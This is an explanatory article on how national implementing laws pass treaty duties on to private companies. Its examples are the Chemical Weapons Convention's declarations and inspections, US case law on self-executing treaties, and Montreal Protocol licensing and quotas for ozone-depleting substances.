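# National implementing laws that pass treaty duties on to private industry

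## How a treaty duty becomes a duty on a company

A treaty binds the states that join it, and companies do not join treaties. A government that wants a treaty to change what private firms make, sell or ship therefore usually needs an implementing law, which is a national statute or regulation that makes the treaty duty binding on people and companies in that state. Such laws apply to makers of industrial chemicals and refrigerants, seed companies, and exporters of machine tools. A treaty on the most capable AI systems would also depend on such laws, because private companies train most of those systems.

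The idea that a treaty is a bargain between governments is old. In *Foster v. Neilson* (1829) the U.S. Supreme Court described a treaty as "in the nature of a contract between two nations, not a legislative act". If one country breaks the treaty, the other complains to that country's government and has no claim under the treaty against the factory or trading company that caused the breach. However, Mulligan (2023) notes in *International Law and Agreements*, a guide for the U.S. Congress, that human rights law and international criminal law came to regulate individuals in some circumstances during the twentieth century. Treaties about industrial goods still mostly bind only governments.

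### From treaty text to fine

An invented treaty article might read, "Each party shall prohibit the export of substance X without its permission." The duty falls on each state party, meaning each state that has accepted the treaty as binding. A trader who ships X the day after the treaty enters into force may not have broken any law, even if the state has already violated the treaty.

Parliament turns the treaty duty into a duty on companies by passing a statute that sets up a licensing system. The statute makes it an offence for any person to export X without a licence, gives a minister the power to grant or refuse one, and sets the maximum penalty. The minister then issues a regulation with details that would clutter the statute or soon go out of date, such as which mixtures count as X and how long the ministry has to answer an application. A licence might then allow one named firm to send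 500 kilograms to one named buyer, on condition that the firm keeps its shipping papers for five years and reports the delivery within thirty days. If the firm sends 700 kilograms and a customs officer notices, the prosecutor brings the charge under the statute, and the charge sheet need not mention the treaty.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, the 1993 treaty that bans chemical weapons and monitors civilian chemical plants, provides real examples of these links. Article VII requires every state party to adopt "the necessary measures" under its own constitutional processes, but leaves the method open. *Collecting Information at the National Level for Declaration* (Tanzman and Kellman, 2000) compares how states implemented this requirement for declarations, the formal reports on activities and facilities that companies submit to their government and governments submit to the treaty organisation.

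Most states authorised an agency to collect the data however it thought best. In New Zealand, the Secretary of Foreign Affairs and Trade could demand information from any person by written notice. Romania wrote the convention's definitions and requirements into its statute in detail. A few countries tied the duty to a permit. In Japan, a manufacturer with a permit had to keep a diary in a form that the ministry prescribed and submit it by fixed dates. Companies had to report before the treaty's deadline for the national declaration, so that officials had time to add up the figures. Swedish firms, for example, reported by 15 January on the past year and by 15 September on the year to come.

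In 2000, countries implementing the same treaty duty differed much more in their penalties for failing to report than in their paperwork. Canadian law allowed a fine of up to $5,000 or 18 months in prison on summary conviction, and up to $500,000 or five years on indictment. Germany set an administrative fine of up to 100,000 marks. Swiss law allowed imprisonment or a fine of up to one million francs, but no more than six months or 100,000 francs if the failure was negligent. Tanzman and Kellman thought that a reporting duty without a penalty was "merely hortatory", and that even a penalty helps only where the government is willing to pay for enforcement.

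### Monist and dualist systems

How much implementing legislation a state needs depends partly on its constitution. A ratified treaty is part of national law in a monist system, but in a dualist system it has no domestic force until a national law enacts it.

The United Kingdom is dualist. Ministers conclude treaties under the Crown's prerogative, but this does not change domestic law, as the Bar Council, the barristers' professional body, points out. Only Parliament can change it. Government guidance that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published as evidence takes the same position and adds that whether a treaty needs legislation depends on its nature and terms.

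Parliament can sometimes implement a treaty by doing little more than copying its text into an Act. Professor Gardiner, in evidence to a UK Parliament committee, cited the Warsaw Convention of 1929 on air transport, whose whole text, in English translation, went into a schedule of the Carriage by Air Act 1932. This method suits a treaty with clear rules that a judge can apply directly. Gardiner thought most treaties were unsuited to it, and the article on substance X shows why. Its words "each party shall prohibit" require states to impose a ban, so copying them into an Act would not itself ban anything.

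Dualism also does not determine how early legislators see a treaty. In the March 2026 debate recorded in the House of Lords' *Treaty Scrutiny in Westminster (International Agreements Committee Report)*, one speaker objected to the habit of citing dualism as a reason to skip parliamentary scrutiny. Many other dualist states require their legislature's consent to at least some treaties before joining them.

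The Netherlands is the usual example on the monist side. The Dutch government called its legal order "moderately monist" in its answer to a questionnaire for the Council of Europe's *Treaties not requiring parliamentary approval* (2026). Under Article 93 of the constitution, treaty provisions whose content can bind all persons do so once the government has published them, and a litigant can rely on them in court. Article 94 disapplies any national rule that conflicts with such a provision. Both articles cover only provisions that are "binding on all persons", and a clause that begins "each party shall" will often fail that test. A University of Amsterdam chapter, *Artikelen 93 en 94 Doorwerking en voorrang internationaal recht*, calls the monist label for the Netherlands uncritical.

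The label matters less for treaties about industry than it seems to. Article 94 removes national rules that conflict with a treaty, but it cannot supply missing rules, and a treaty on exports leaves many of them out.

The need for national law is clearest for punishment. Article 16 of the Dutch Constitution permits punishment only for acts that were already offences in law, and Article 89 leaves it to Acts of Parliament to determine penalties. A treaty duty to prohibit exports contains no maximum fine and no rule on whether carelessness is enough for a conviction. A treaty can oblige a state to have a national authority, the government body that applies the implementing law to companies and deals with the treaty organisation, but national law has to choose the ministry that will issue licences and give it powers and a budget. Officials also need a legal right to enter a plant against the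 owner's will. The Dutch General Administrative Law Act lets inspectors enter any place, except a home without the occupant's consent, but only if a legal rule has charged them with supervising compliance.

Before a treaty enters into force in the Netherlands, the responsible ministry checks whether it needs implementing measures. A treaty that needs legislation cannot take effect on signature. Parliament must approve it expressly by statute, not through the tacit procedure, which counts thirty days of silence as consent. The European Union also implements some treaty duties itself, through regulations that directly bind companies in every member state.

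### Self-executing treaties in the United States

The United States fits neither label well. Its constitution makes treaties part of "the supreme Law of the Land", which sounds monist, but its courts apply only some treaty provisions without a statute. These provisions are called self-executing.

The distinction goes back to *Foster v. Neilson*, a dispute over land east of the Mississippi. The claimants held under a grant that a Spanish governor had made in 1804, in territory that the United States already regarded as its own. They relied on the later treaty by which Spain ceded Florida. Its eighth article provided that earlier Spanish grants "shall be ratified and confirmed" to the people in possession. Chief Justice Marshall read this as a promise that the legislature would confirm the grants. If the article itself had confirmed them, he reasoned, it would have acted directly on the titles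 and repealed any conflicting statute. Congress had not passed a confirming act, so the claimants lost. Four years later, in *United States v. Percheman*, Marshall compared the Spanish text of the same article and dropped his earlier reading. He now read the verb as confirming the grants by the treaty's own force, so no Act of Congress was needed.

The main modern precedent is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). José Ernesto Medellín, a Mexican national, was on death row in Texas for murder. The police had never told him that the Vienna Convention on Consular Relations gave him the right to have the Mexican consulate informed of his arrest. In 2004 the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, held that the United States had violated the convention in the cases of 51 Mexicans, including Medellín, and owed them a review of their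 convictions and sentences. President George W. Bush announced that state courts would carry out the ruling. The Texas court refused, and the Supreme Court upheld the refusal.

In Medellín v. Texas, nobody denied that the United States had an international obligation, but the parties disputed whether a Texas judge had to act on it. Under Article 94 of the UN Charter, each member "undertakes to comply" with the decisions of the International Court of Justice. The majority read those words as a commitment to future action by governments, not an instruction to judges. The only remedy in the article is an appeal to the Security Council, where the United States has a veto. The President could not make the obligation binding on Texas courts either, because turning a non-self-executing treaty into domestic law is up to Congress.

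Sloss (2012), in *Executing Foster v. Neilson*, argues that courts in this line of cases are looking for a "fictitious intent" of the treaty makers. Sloss wants courts to separate what the treaty obliges the country to do from the purely domestic question of which branch of government has authority to do it. The criticism is persuasive, because negotiators from dozens of countries are very unlikely to have had a view on how Congress and the Texas courts should divide that work.

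The dispute may matter little for a treaty aimed at companies, though. Lower courts have reached the same result on different grounds. Mulligan cites decisions under which a treaty provision cannot by itself create criminal liability, raise revenue or spend public money, because the Constitution reserves those powers to Congress. The Supreme Court has not ruled directly on this. If the lower courts are right, nobody could be imprisoned in the United States for violating even an article that read "no person shall export X" without a statute.

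Another open question is whether Congress has a duty to pass that statute. No court has settled it, though it has been debated since 1796, when Alexander Hamilton argued that the House of Representatives had to fund the Jay Treaty with Britain. James Madison, then a member of the House, answered that a chamber obliged to carry out every treaty would have no will of its own.

### No excuse abroad

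None of these domestic difficulties excuses the state towards its treaty partners. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969*, which sets general rules for treaties, requires parties in Article 26 to perform their treaties in good faith. Under Article 27, a party "may not invoke the provisions of its internal law as justification" for failing to do so. The one exception, in Article 46, is limited to a manifest breach of a fundamental domestic rule about who may conclude treaties. The United States has never ratified the convention, but its courts and executive generally treat it as a statement of customary law on many matters.

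The gap between international and domestic law can be wide. Texas executed Medellín in August 2008, and in January 2009 the International Court of Justice held that the execution had put the United States in breach of one of the court's orders. *International Agreements and U.S. Law*, a guide from the American Society of International Law, explains that Congress may deliberately override an earlier treaty in domestic law, but the country is then in breach towards its treaty partners. American judges try hard to read the statute and the treaty so that they agree.

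If a state ratifies the treaty but never passes a law to implement it, the state fails in its duty, but its companies can still export substance X legally. Other governments can press that state to act, but they cannot use the treaty to fine the exporters. The state cannot fine them either, because it has no law that allows it to.

### Federations

In a federation, the government that signs a treaty may lack the power to legislate on the treaty's subject. The United States and Canada have dealt with this problem in opposite ways.

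In 1916 the United States and Britain, acting for Canada, agreed to protect migratory birds and to propose the necessary measures to their legislatures. Two federal district courts had struck down an earlier Act of Congress on the same subject, holding that it intruded on the states' powers. Congress legislated again in 1918 to carry out the treaty, and Missouri sued to stop a federal game warden from enforcing the new Act. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the Act in *Missouri v. Holland* (1920). Justice Holmes reasoned that if the treaty was valid, a statute to execute it was also valid, as a "necessary and proper" means of using the government's powers. He found no obstacle in the Tenth Amendment, which reserves undelegated powers to the states. His reasoning means that a treaty can widen what Congress may regulate. Justice Scalia, in *Bond v. United States* (2014), derided Holmes's claim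 about the statute as an "unreasoned and citation-less sentence", but the Court has not overturned the decision.

Canada's Parliament tried something similar in 1935, with three statutes to carry out International Labour Organization conventions on working hours, weekly rest and minimum wages. Ontario, New Brunswick and British Columbia opposed them. The Judicial Committee of the Privy Council in London, then Canada's final court of appeal, ruled against the federal government in *The Attorney General of Canada v The Attorney General of Ontario* (1937), usually known as the *Labour Conventions* case. Lord Atkin compared the division of powers between Parliament and the provinces to a ship's "watertight compartments". He held that the federal government could not gain legislative power by making promises to foreign countries, so working conditions remained a provincial matter.

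Canadian courts have since become more willing to accept overlapping federal and provincial powers, but the ruling still stands. Its effect depends on the subject of the treaty. The federal government can control exports and define crimes, so it could deal with substance X without the provinces, and it has a chemical weapons statute. A treaty on working conditions inside ordinary firms would need the provinces to legislate, and any of them could refuse.

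The Kingdom of the Netherlands consists of four countries. If one country's lack of national rules obstructs the ratification of a treaty, the Kingdom may make the rules itself.

### The working parts of an implementing law

Constitutions differ, but a law that has to reach companies needs much the same equipment everywhere. Some of it may already exist. The OPCW, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, advises states to begin with a review of the laws they have, and Sweden was able to gather much of its chemical data through existing controls on health and environmental hazards. A complete law has ten parts:

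1. Definitions of the item, the activity and the people covered. A control list, meaning the list of substances, goods or technologies to which the duties apply, usually does most of this work.
2. Prohibitions addressed to "any person", so that they catch companies and individuals as well as public bodies.
3. Licensing for what the treaty allows under conditions. Tanzman and Kellman admit that permits can be onerous, but a permit system also gives the government a register of who handles the item.
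4. Reporting: who keeps which records, in what format and by what date. Firms that have never heard of the treaty are the hard cases, and the law needs some way to find them.
5. Access for inspectors, with powers to enter premises, take samples and copy documents. If the treaty provides for international inspectors, they need a right of entry too.
6. Confidentiality. Declarations can expose production methods and customer lists. Tanzman and Kellman suggest a formal system for marking business secrets and penalties for wrongful disclosure, partly because firms report more willingly when they trust the recipient.
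7. Penalties, including rules on intent and on who answers for a company. Under the Australian chemical weapons law a company answered for its staff's conduct unless it could show reasonable precautions and due diligence. The British law also made a director guilty if the offence came about through that director's consent, connivance or neglect.
8. Reach over nationals abroad. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires states to extend their criminal law to their nationals anywhere in the world, but that clause covers only natural persons. A company that moves the forbidden work to a foreign subsidiary may escape unless the statute goes further than the treaty.
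9. A national authority. For a country with hardly any chemical industry, according to the OPCW, one or two people inside a ministry can be enough; a country with a large one may need a separate agency. The body that deals with the treaty organisation may know little about business, and Japan, Korea and New Zealand gave the job of collecting company data to a different agency.
10. A way to update lists. If every new entry on a control list needs a fresh Act of Parliament, the national list will lag behind the treaty's. The usual answer is to let a minister amend the list by order. The Netherlands also exempts amendments to the annex of an approved treaty from parliamentary approval. That is quick, but it means that a company's duties can grow without a vote by anyone the public elected to write laws.

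## Chemical weapons: national laws that open factories to inspection

Most chemicals that could go into a chemical weapon also have peaceful uses, and private companies make them. The 193 states parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention have therefore agreed to let inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) enter commercial chemical plants and compare what they find with what the owners have reported, which is unusual in an arms treaty. National law has to require the owners to file these reports and admit the inspectors.

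### What the convention requires of industry

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and the type and quantity fit that purpose. Arms-control lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. The convention also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, which determine how closely the OPCW monitors peaceful industry. Sims (2003), in *The Importance of National Implementing Legislation for the Chemical Weapons Convention*, stresses that the ban reaches well beyond the chemicals on these lists.

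Schedule 1 contains nerve agents, mustard gas and some of their precursors, which have almost no commercial use. A country may hold no more than one tonne of them in total. Schedule 2 chemicals have some commercial uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is a solvent for ballpoint ink and also a precursor of mustard gas. Industry makes Schedule 3 chemicals in bulk. One of them is phosgene, which was used as a poison gas in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. The convention also covers plants that make large amounts of other organic chemicals, because their owners could convert the equipment to make chemical weapons.

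| Group | Example | Yearly output above which a plant must report | Notice before a routine inspection | U.S. firms or plants affected (1997 estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin | 100 grams | 24 hours | 10 |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 48 hours | 100 |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene | 30 tonnes | 120 hours | 1,000 |
| Other organic chemicals | Methanol | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes if they contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 120 hours | 3,000 |

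The American estimates come from FindLaw's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, an advisory that the law firm Pillsbury Madison & Sutro wrote for its clients in 1997. It warned makers of paint, paper, pesticides and car parts that the treaty might apply to them too.

Articles VI and VII of the treaty text published by the OPCW place all these duties on governments. Article VI begins with a right to make and use toxic chemicals for peaceful purposes. It then requires each state to restrict the chemicals to those purposes, to declare the relevant plants within 30 days of joining and every year afterwards, and to give inspectors access. Companies also get some protection, because the OPCW must avoid "undue intrusion" into legitimate chemical work.

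Article VII details the general duty to legislate. A state must forbid people and companies from doing anything the convention forbids the state to do, and it must back the ban with penal legislation, which, according to an OPCW note, includes administrative as well as criminal sanctions. It must also help other states with their investigations, name a national authority and tell the OPCW what laws it has made. Sims adds that early legislation can settle inspectors' right of entry, privileges and immunities before they arrive.

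### From production figures to an inspection

Suppose a company in Ohio makes 40 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year and sells it to ink manufacturers. The reporting threshold for this chemical is one tonne, so after the end of the year the plant manager fills in a declaration for the Department of Commerce. It lists the plant's location, main activities and production capacity, and states how much thiodiglycol the plant made and for what purpose. The company also reports what it expects to make the following year.

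Commerce collects the declarations from all such plants. They then go to the State Department, which the U.S. Code's *Designation of United States National Authority* makes the point of contact with the OPCW. The United States must send its declaration for the past year to The Hague within 90 days of the year's end. That declaration includes the company's 40 tonnes, so if the figure is wrong, the government has made a false declaration.

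A plant that makes more than ten tonnes of thiodiglycol is open to routine inspection. When the OPCW chooses a Schedule 2 plant to inspect, it considers the danger of the chemical, the features of the site and the results of earlier visits. Once the OPCW notifies the United States, the U.S. Code requires the national authority to send the plant a written notice within six hours, or as soon as possible after that, with the inspectors' names and the reason for the choice.

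The inspectors compare the plant's records with the declaration. If the company made 40 tonnes and shipped 37, they look for the other three tonnes in the tanks. They also check that nobody is making a Schedule 1 chemical on the site. If they find a discrepancy, the OPCW raises it with the American government.

### Three years without inspections in the United States

The United States Senate approved the convention on 24 April 1997, five days before it took effect. The first American declaration was due about a month later, but no law yet required private companies to supply the data.

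The law firm had predicted in its advisory that the reporting deadlines would slip. In the spring of 1997, an implementing bill was before the Senate but not the House of Representatives. The Commerce bureau that would handle the declarations said it needed 42 more staff and another $5 million.

Congress passed the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act in October 1998. President Clinton divided the work among departments in a June 1999 executive order, and the Commerce Department issued its regulations at the end of December. The OPCW made its first inspection of an American commercial plant in May 2000, three years after the treaty took effect. Until then, European and Japanese companies had been opening their plants to inspectors, unlike their American competitors.

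### Warrants, samples and the president's veto

American companies feared for their trade secrets, and the 1998 act has many safeguards for them. Under the U.S. Code, the government must ask the owner's consent before any inspection, and the owner may refuse "for any reason or no reason". Under another section, an agreement between the United States and the OPCW about a particular plant may not take away that right.

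If the owner of the Ohio plant refuses a routine inspection, the government asks a judge for an administrative search warrant. It must show, among other things, that the convention is in force, that the plant must report, that the OPCW followed its own procedures in choosing it, and that the site has not already had two routine inspections that year. For Schedule 3 plants and makers of other organic chemicals, it must also show that the visit will not take the national total above 20 in the year. The government does not need to suspect the owner of anything. If the government's affidavit covers all these points, the judge must issue the warrant promptly. An owner can therefore insist on a warrant, but wilfully obstructing an authorised inspection is unlawful.

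The warrant requirement follows from the American constitution. The Supreme Court ruled in 1978 that workplace safety inspectors need a warrant when a business refuses them entry, and Congress could hardly give foreign inspectors more power than domestic ones. The requirement does little to weaken the treaty, because a routine warrant adds a step but makes the inspection only slightly less certain.

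Challenge inspections are harder to reconcile with American search law. Under Article IX any state party can ask the OPCW to inspect any place in another state party that it suspects of a violation. If the owner refuses, American law requires a criminal search warrant, for which a judge must find probable cause. The accusing government may have only intelligence that it does not want to show to an American court. The convention partly allows for this by letting the inspected state consider its constitutional rules on searches when it decides how much access to give. Nobody knows how a judge would treat a request for such a warrant, because no state asked for a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

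Congress also limited what inspectors may see and take. They may not examine financial, pricing, personnel, research or patent data unless the convention requires it. The owner decides who draws a sample, and no sample from an inspection in the United States may go to a laboratory abroad. This protects companies whose trade secret is the composition of a product. But in a dispute, the OPCW would have to rely on a laboratory in the inspected country, and other governments might not accept the result.

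The escort rules also reflect companies' worries. An FBI agent must accompany each team, while staff of the federal environmental and workplace safety agencies may not. The law firm had advised its clients to keep those two agencies out, so that a weapons inspection would not turn into a search for pollution or safety violations.

The president's power to refuse inspections is the exception with the weakest basis in the treaty. Under the U.S. Code, the president may refuse an inspection of any facility in the United States if the inspection "may pose a threat to the national security interests" of the country. Article VI contains no such exception. The clause would protect the president in an American court, but it would not excuse the United States from its duties to other parties. If another party wrote the same clause into its own statute, the United States would be in a weak position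 to object.

### A chemical weapons charge for a poisoned door handle

The act also made it a federal crime for any person to possess or use a chemical weapon, using the treaty's broad definition of the term. That breadth led to a case that the treaty's negotiators probably did not foresee.

Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned that her close friend was pregnant by Bond's husband. She took an arsenic compound from her employer, bought another toxic chemical online and, over several months in 2006 and 2007, spread them on the friend's door handle, car door and letterbox. The friend usually noticed the powder and suffered one minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond with using a chemical weapon, and a court sentenced her to six years in prison.

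The charge fit the wording of the act, because the substances were toxic and hurting a rival is not a peaceful purpose. Bond argued that punishing an ordinary assault was a matter for Pennsylvania and that a treaty could not give Congress the power to do so. The government relied on *Missouri v. Holland*, the precedent on statutes that carry out treaties.

In *Bond v. United States* (2014), all nine justices ruled for Bond, but for different reasons. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for six justices, avoided the constitutional question. He held that courts should not read a federal statute as reaching local crime unless Congress has clearly said so, and that the act did not clearly cover a case like Bond's. Justices Scalia, Thomas and Alito would have decided the constitutional question. Scalia thought that the act plainly covered Bond's conduct and that Congress had no power to pass such a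 law.

The decision did not change the rules on company reports and inspections. It also left little practical gap in US compliance, since state law punishes assault and the majority accepted that the act still applies to terrorism and assassination. But it complicates the drafting of implementing laws. Article VII requires each government to forbid individuals from doing anything the treaty forbids governments to do. The simplest way to meet that duty is to copy the treaty's definition, but when Congress did so, the Court read the copied definition more narrowly than its wording.

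### India's act of 2000

India attached parts of the treaty to its implementing law. *Provisions of the Convention Which Shall Have the Force of Law*, a text from India's national authority (NACWC), begins with Article I, in which "each State Party" undertakes never to make or use chemical weapons. That wording binds only the state. The government also proposed separate prohibitions and penalties, according to the statement of objects on Indian Kanoon, a legal database.

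It also proposed compulsory registration for anyone engaged in activities that the convention covers, so officials would have a list of firms before the first declaration arrived. The Indian national authority was to check declarations for accuracy and completeness, negotiate agreements about individual plants and coordinate the OPCW's inspections. In the United States, the State Department is the national authority, but the Commerce Department handles most dealings with companies.

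### How many states have a law

The most complete count is the OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025), which gives the position at 31 July 2025. It measures national laws against seven "initial measures". The states parties agreed on these in 2013 as the minimum for a country that has no chemical weapons and no plants to declare. Such a country needs:

- definitions of the treaty's main terms;
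- controls on toxic and scheduled chemicals, with reports on imports and exports;
- the convention's prohibitions;
- penalties;
- criminal law that applies to its nationals abroad;
- a legal basis for further regulations;
- a national authority.

Countries with declarable plants need more, including rules on production reports and inspectors' access.

| What states have reported | 2013 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
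| Some implementing law | 142 | 166 |
| Law covers all initial measures | 107 | 130 |
| Law covers only some of them | 35 | 36 |
| No law, or no information | 47 | 27 |
| Full legal provision for inspectors' access | 95 | 118 |
| Full protection of confidential information | 94 | 127 |

The number of states parties with laws covering all key areas has risen slowly. Sims reported in 2003 that only 42 had such laws, 28% of the total. By July 2012 the number was 88, according to an earlier OPCW report. It rose to 107 a year later, but that increase is hard to interpret because the OPCW changed its criteria in 2013. Since then the number has grown by fewer than two a year. At that pace, the remaining 63 states would need more than thirty years to pass complete laws.

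All 23 states parties in Eastern Europe have complete laws, compared with 25 of 52 in Africa, 38 of 56 in Asia and 18 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean. Iceland, Andorra and San Marino are wealthy but also have gaps, so money does not explain everything. The OPCW cites competing priorities, elections that bring in ministers who know nothing about the subject, staff turnover and a shortage of people who can draft such a law. Of the 27 states in the bottom group, 25 have told the OPCW that they have a draft. Some drafts have been stuck for years, and the Gambia, Niger and Somalia have abandoned theirs and will start again.

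Every state party except Somalia has named a national authority. A government can do that by letter, while an implementing law has to pass through parliament. At least 26 countries therefore have a national authority but have not reported an implementing law that would let it demand figures from a company.

A common reply is that little is lost because countries without a law have hardly any chemical industry. This is partly true. Tuvalu, Tonga and the Marshall Islands are among the 27 without a law, and they have little for an inspector to visit. The 118 states with full provision for access also should not be compared with all 193, because a state with no declarable plants does not need the provision.

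A lack of chemical industry does not excuse the missing initial measures, which the parties designed for countries without chemical plants. It is a fair explanation for a small national authority, but a poor one for having no criminal law, because precursors can still pass through a country's ports and a person can mix a poison in a kitchen. Libya and Syria, which have both had chemical weapons programmes, are also among the 27. Nigeria, Kuwait and Bahrain have large oil and gas industries, but their laws cover only some of the measures.

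### How far the figures can be trusted

All of these numbers are based on governments' own reports. In March 2025 the OPCW asked every state party for an update, and 136 replied. For the other 57, it generally kept the status from earlier reports. States without a reported law were the least likely to reply, with only nine of the 27 doing so.

Some states described their laws as less complete than they had in earlier replies. When the OPCW asked for an explanation, some of them corrected their answers. The OPCW attributes part of the problem to poor record-keeping in ministries, where the official who filled in last year's form may have changed jobs. Some governments admit that they have no full overview of their own laws on the subject. Since 2020, states have been able to reply on an online platform that shows their earlier answers, which makes contradictions easier to spot, but only 40%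 of the 2025 submissions were made through it.

By July 2025, 159 states had sent the OPCW the text of some or all of their measures, and it reviews drafts and existing statutes when a state asks. This makes the figures more reliable than a questionnaire alone would. However, the texts are not evidence that national officials issue the licences or visit the plants.

Small changes in the totals therefore deserve caution. OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2024) put the number of complete laws at 128. The total rose to 130 in 2025, when the OPCW moved the Philippines and Samoa into the complete group after reviewing their latest submissions and other information. The increase may owe as much to better paperwork as to new legislation. The number of states reporting rules on initial declarations fell from 177 in 2013 to 159 in 2025, and repeals are unlikely to explain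 the drop.

The numbers also show little about whom a law covers. Sims cites the British act of 1996, whose first draft left it unclear whether government scientists, soldiers and ministers were covered. Campaigners pointed to Australian and Canadian laws that bound the Crown, and Parliament added a section that applies the act to public servants as to everyone else.

### When the treaty's list changes

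In November 2019 the states parties agreed to add chemicals to Schedule 1, including Novichok nerve agents. One of these agents had poisoned a former Russian spy and his daughter in Salisbury, England, in 2018. The changes took effect for every party on 7 June 2020. No state had to ratify them, but many had to change their own laws before the new entries applied to companies.

Five years later, the OPCW had recorded only 82 of the 193 states parties as having adopted the changes into national law. Another 12 had begun the process. The remaining 99 had either not acted or not told the OPCW that they had, and they included all the countries that had no law to amend.

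Much of the delay depends on how a country's law refers to the schedules. The OPCW found at least four methods:

1. The implementing law has the schedules in an annex. Parliament normally has to amend the law, unless it has given a minister power to change the annex.
2. The schedules are in an annex to regulations or administrative directives. A ministry can usually replace them without a vote in parliament, but it still has to act.
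3. The chemicals appear in a national control list, often together with other goods that have civilian and military uses. The agency in charge must add the new entries.
4. The law refers directly to the schedules in the convention's own annex.

A law can cover newly listed chemicals automatically only if it refers directly to the treaty's annex, and even then the wording matters. A law that refers to the annex "as amended from time to time" covers new chemicals on the same day the treaty does. If a court reads the reference as meaning the annex as it stood when parliament passed the law, the old list stays in force. The OPCW's figure of 82 includes both states that amended their laws and states that did not need to, so it does not show how many chose the automatic method.

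A complete national law can thus become incomplete if it isn't amended when the treaty adds new chemicals. All 23 Eastern European parties have laws that cover the initial measures, but the OPCW had recorded the new chemicals in the laws of only 12.

If a national law adopts the general purpose criterion, banning every toxic chemical that someone holds for a hostile purpose, a person who makes a Novichok as a weapon commits a crime whether or not it is on the list. But a laboratory that makes one of the new chemicals for research may need no permit under the old list and may have no duty to declare it. Its government would still owe the OPCW a declaration but would have no legal means of getting the figures.

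## Ozone-depleting substances: licences for producers and traders

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits how much of certain gases each country may make and use. It first covered chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which cooled refrigerators and propelled spray cans, and halons, which put out fires. Both destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. The parties later added hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), substitutes that destroy less ozone. They added hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not deplete ozone but warm the climate, in the Kigali Amendment of 2016. Countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office.

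Each of the Montreal Protocol's 198 parties reports its national production, imports and exports once a year, and the treaty leaves it to each government to keep its companies within the national limit. No international inspectors visit refrigerant plants the way OPCW teams visit chemical plants.

### From a national cap to company allowances

The protocol caps production and consumption separately. "Consumption" has a special meaning here, which UNEP, the UN Environment Programme, put in plain words in UNEP's *ODS Import/Export Licensing Systems Resource Module* (1999), a training book for officials:

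consumption = production + imports − exports

The formula lets governments count the gas at factories and ports, where they have far fewer firms to watch, instead of measuring leaks from millions of refrigerators. The 1987 treaty text, printed in East Germany's law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1989), also weights each substance by its power to destroy ozone. A tonne of CFC-11 counts as one tonne, and a tonne of HCFC-22 as 0.055 tonnes. For HFCs, the weight is the gas's warming effect, so a tonne of HFC-134a counts as 1,430 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Gas that a company destroys by an approved method, or turns entirely into another chemical, does not count as production.

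An invented country has three companies, Alpha, Beta and Gamma. In the base year, Alpha makes 800 tonnes of CFC-11 and exports 200, while Beta imports 300 tonnes and Gamma imports 100. National consumption is 800 + 400 − 200 = 1,000 tonnes. The treaty then cuts the caps on production and consumption to 60% of base-year levels and later to 30%, and the government divides each cap among the companies according to their base-year shares.

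| Tonnes a year | Base year | Caps at 60% | Caps at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha may produce | 800 | 480 | 240 |
| Alpha may sell at home | 600 | 360 | 180 |
| Beta may import | 300 | 180 | 90 |
| Gamma may import | 100 | 60 | 30 |
| National consumption | 1,000 | 600 | 300 |

At the 60% stage, Alpha can make 480 tonnes but sell only 360 at home, so it has to export the other 120. National consumption is then 480 tonnes produced + 240 imported − 120 exported = 600 tonnes. If Gamma imports 80 tonnes instead of 60 and the others use their full allowances, consumption is 620 tonnes and the country is in breach of the protocol. Gamma has broken no law unless national law forbids companies from importing more than their allowance.

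The Montreal Protocol would also allow a government to auction allowances under the cap or give them all to one company. Dividing the cap by past sales benefits established firms, which receive valuable permits for free. A company that started importing after the base year gets no allowance unless the government reserves some. Governments usually set import quotas for one calendar year, according to UNEP's *Policy*, a guide for developing countries. Some create them by administrative order, because that can be easier than amending the law on ozone-depleting substances.

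### Article 4B and the duty to license trade

For its first decade, the Montreal Protocol had no general requirement that governments license trade in ozone-depleting substances. A government could add up customs statistics at the end of the year, but by then it was too late to keep the country within its limit. Smuggling of CFCs had also begun by the mid-1990s.

In 1997 the parties to the Montreal Protocol added Article 4B, which requires each party to license imports and exports of controlled substances by 1 January 2000 or within three months of the amendment taking effect for it, whichever is later. The duty covers used, recycled and reclaimed gas as well as new gas, so a smuggler cannot avoid the licence requirement by labelling a cylinder of new CFCs as recycled. Each party must also report to the Ozone Secretariat within three months of introducing its licensing system.

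The Kigali Amendment extended the licensing duty to HFCs. The WTO's guide to the trade rules, *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer and Montreal Protocol*, gives the starting date as 1 January 2019 or three months after the amendment takes effect for a party, whichever is later. Developing countries could wait until 2021.

Article 4B does not specify whether a licence covers one shipment or a whole year, or set a penalty for trading without one. It does not require company quotas, although a country with a cap would find it hard to manage without them. UNEP accepts that licensing alone will not eliminate smuggling. A licensing system gives officials a list of legitimate traders, and it works better when quotas limit how much each trader may ship.

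According to the Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department's *Ozone Depleting Substances*, an exporter in Hong Kong must give the licence to the owner of the ship, aircraft or vehicle before the goods leave. The exporter must also notify the department within 14 days of the export, and should support the notification with the bill of lading and invoices. Officials can then compare the licensed quantity with the quantity exported. The British guidance *Applying for a licence to import or export ozone-depleting substances* lists the few trades still allowed under licence, such as chemicals for laboratories and halons for aircraft fire extinguishers.

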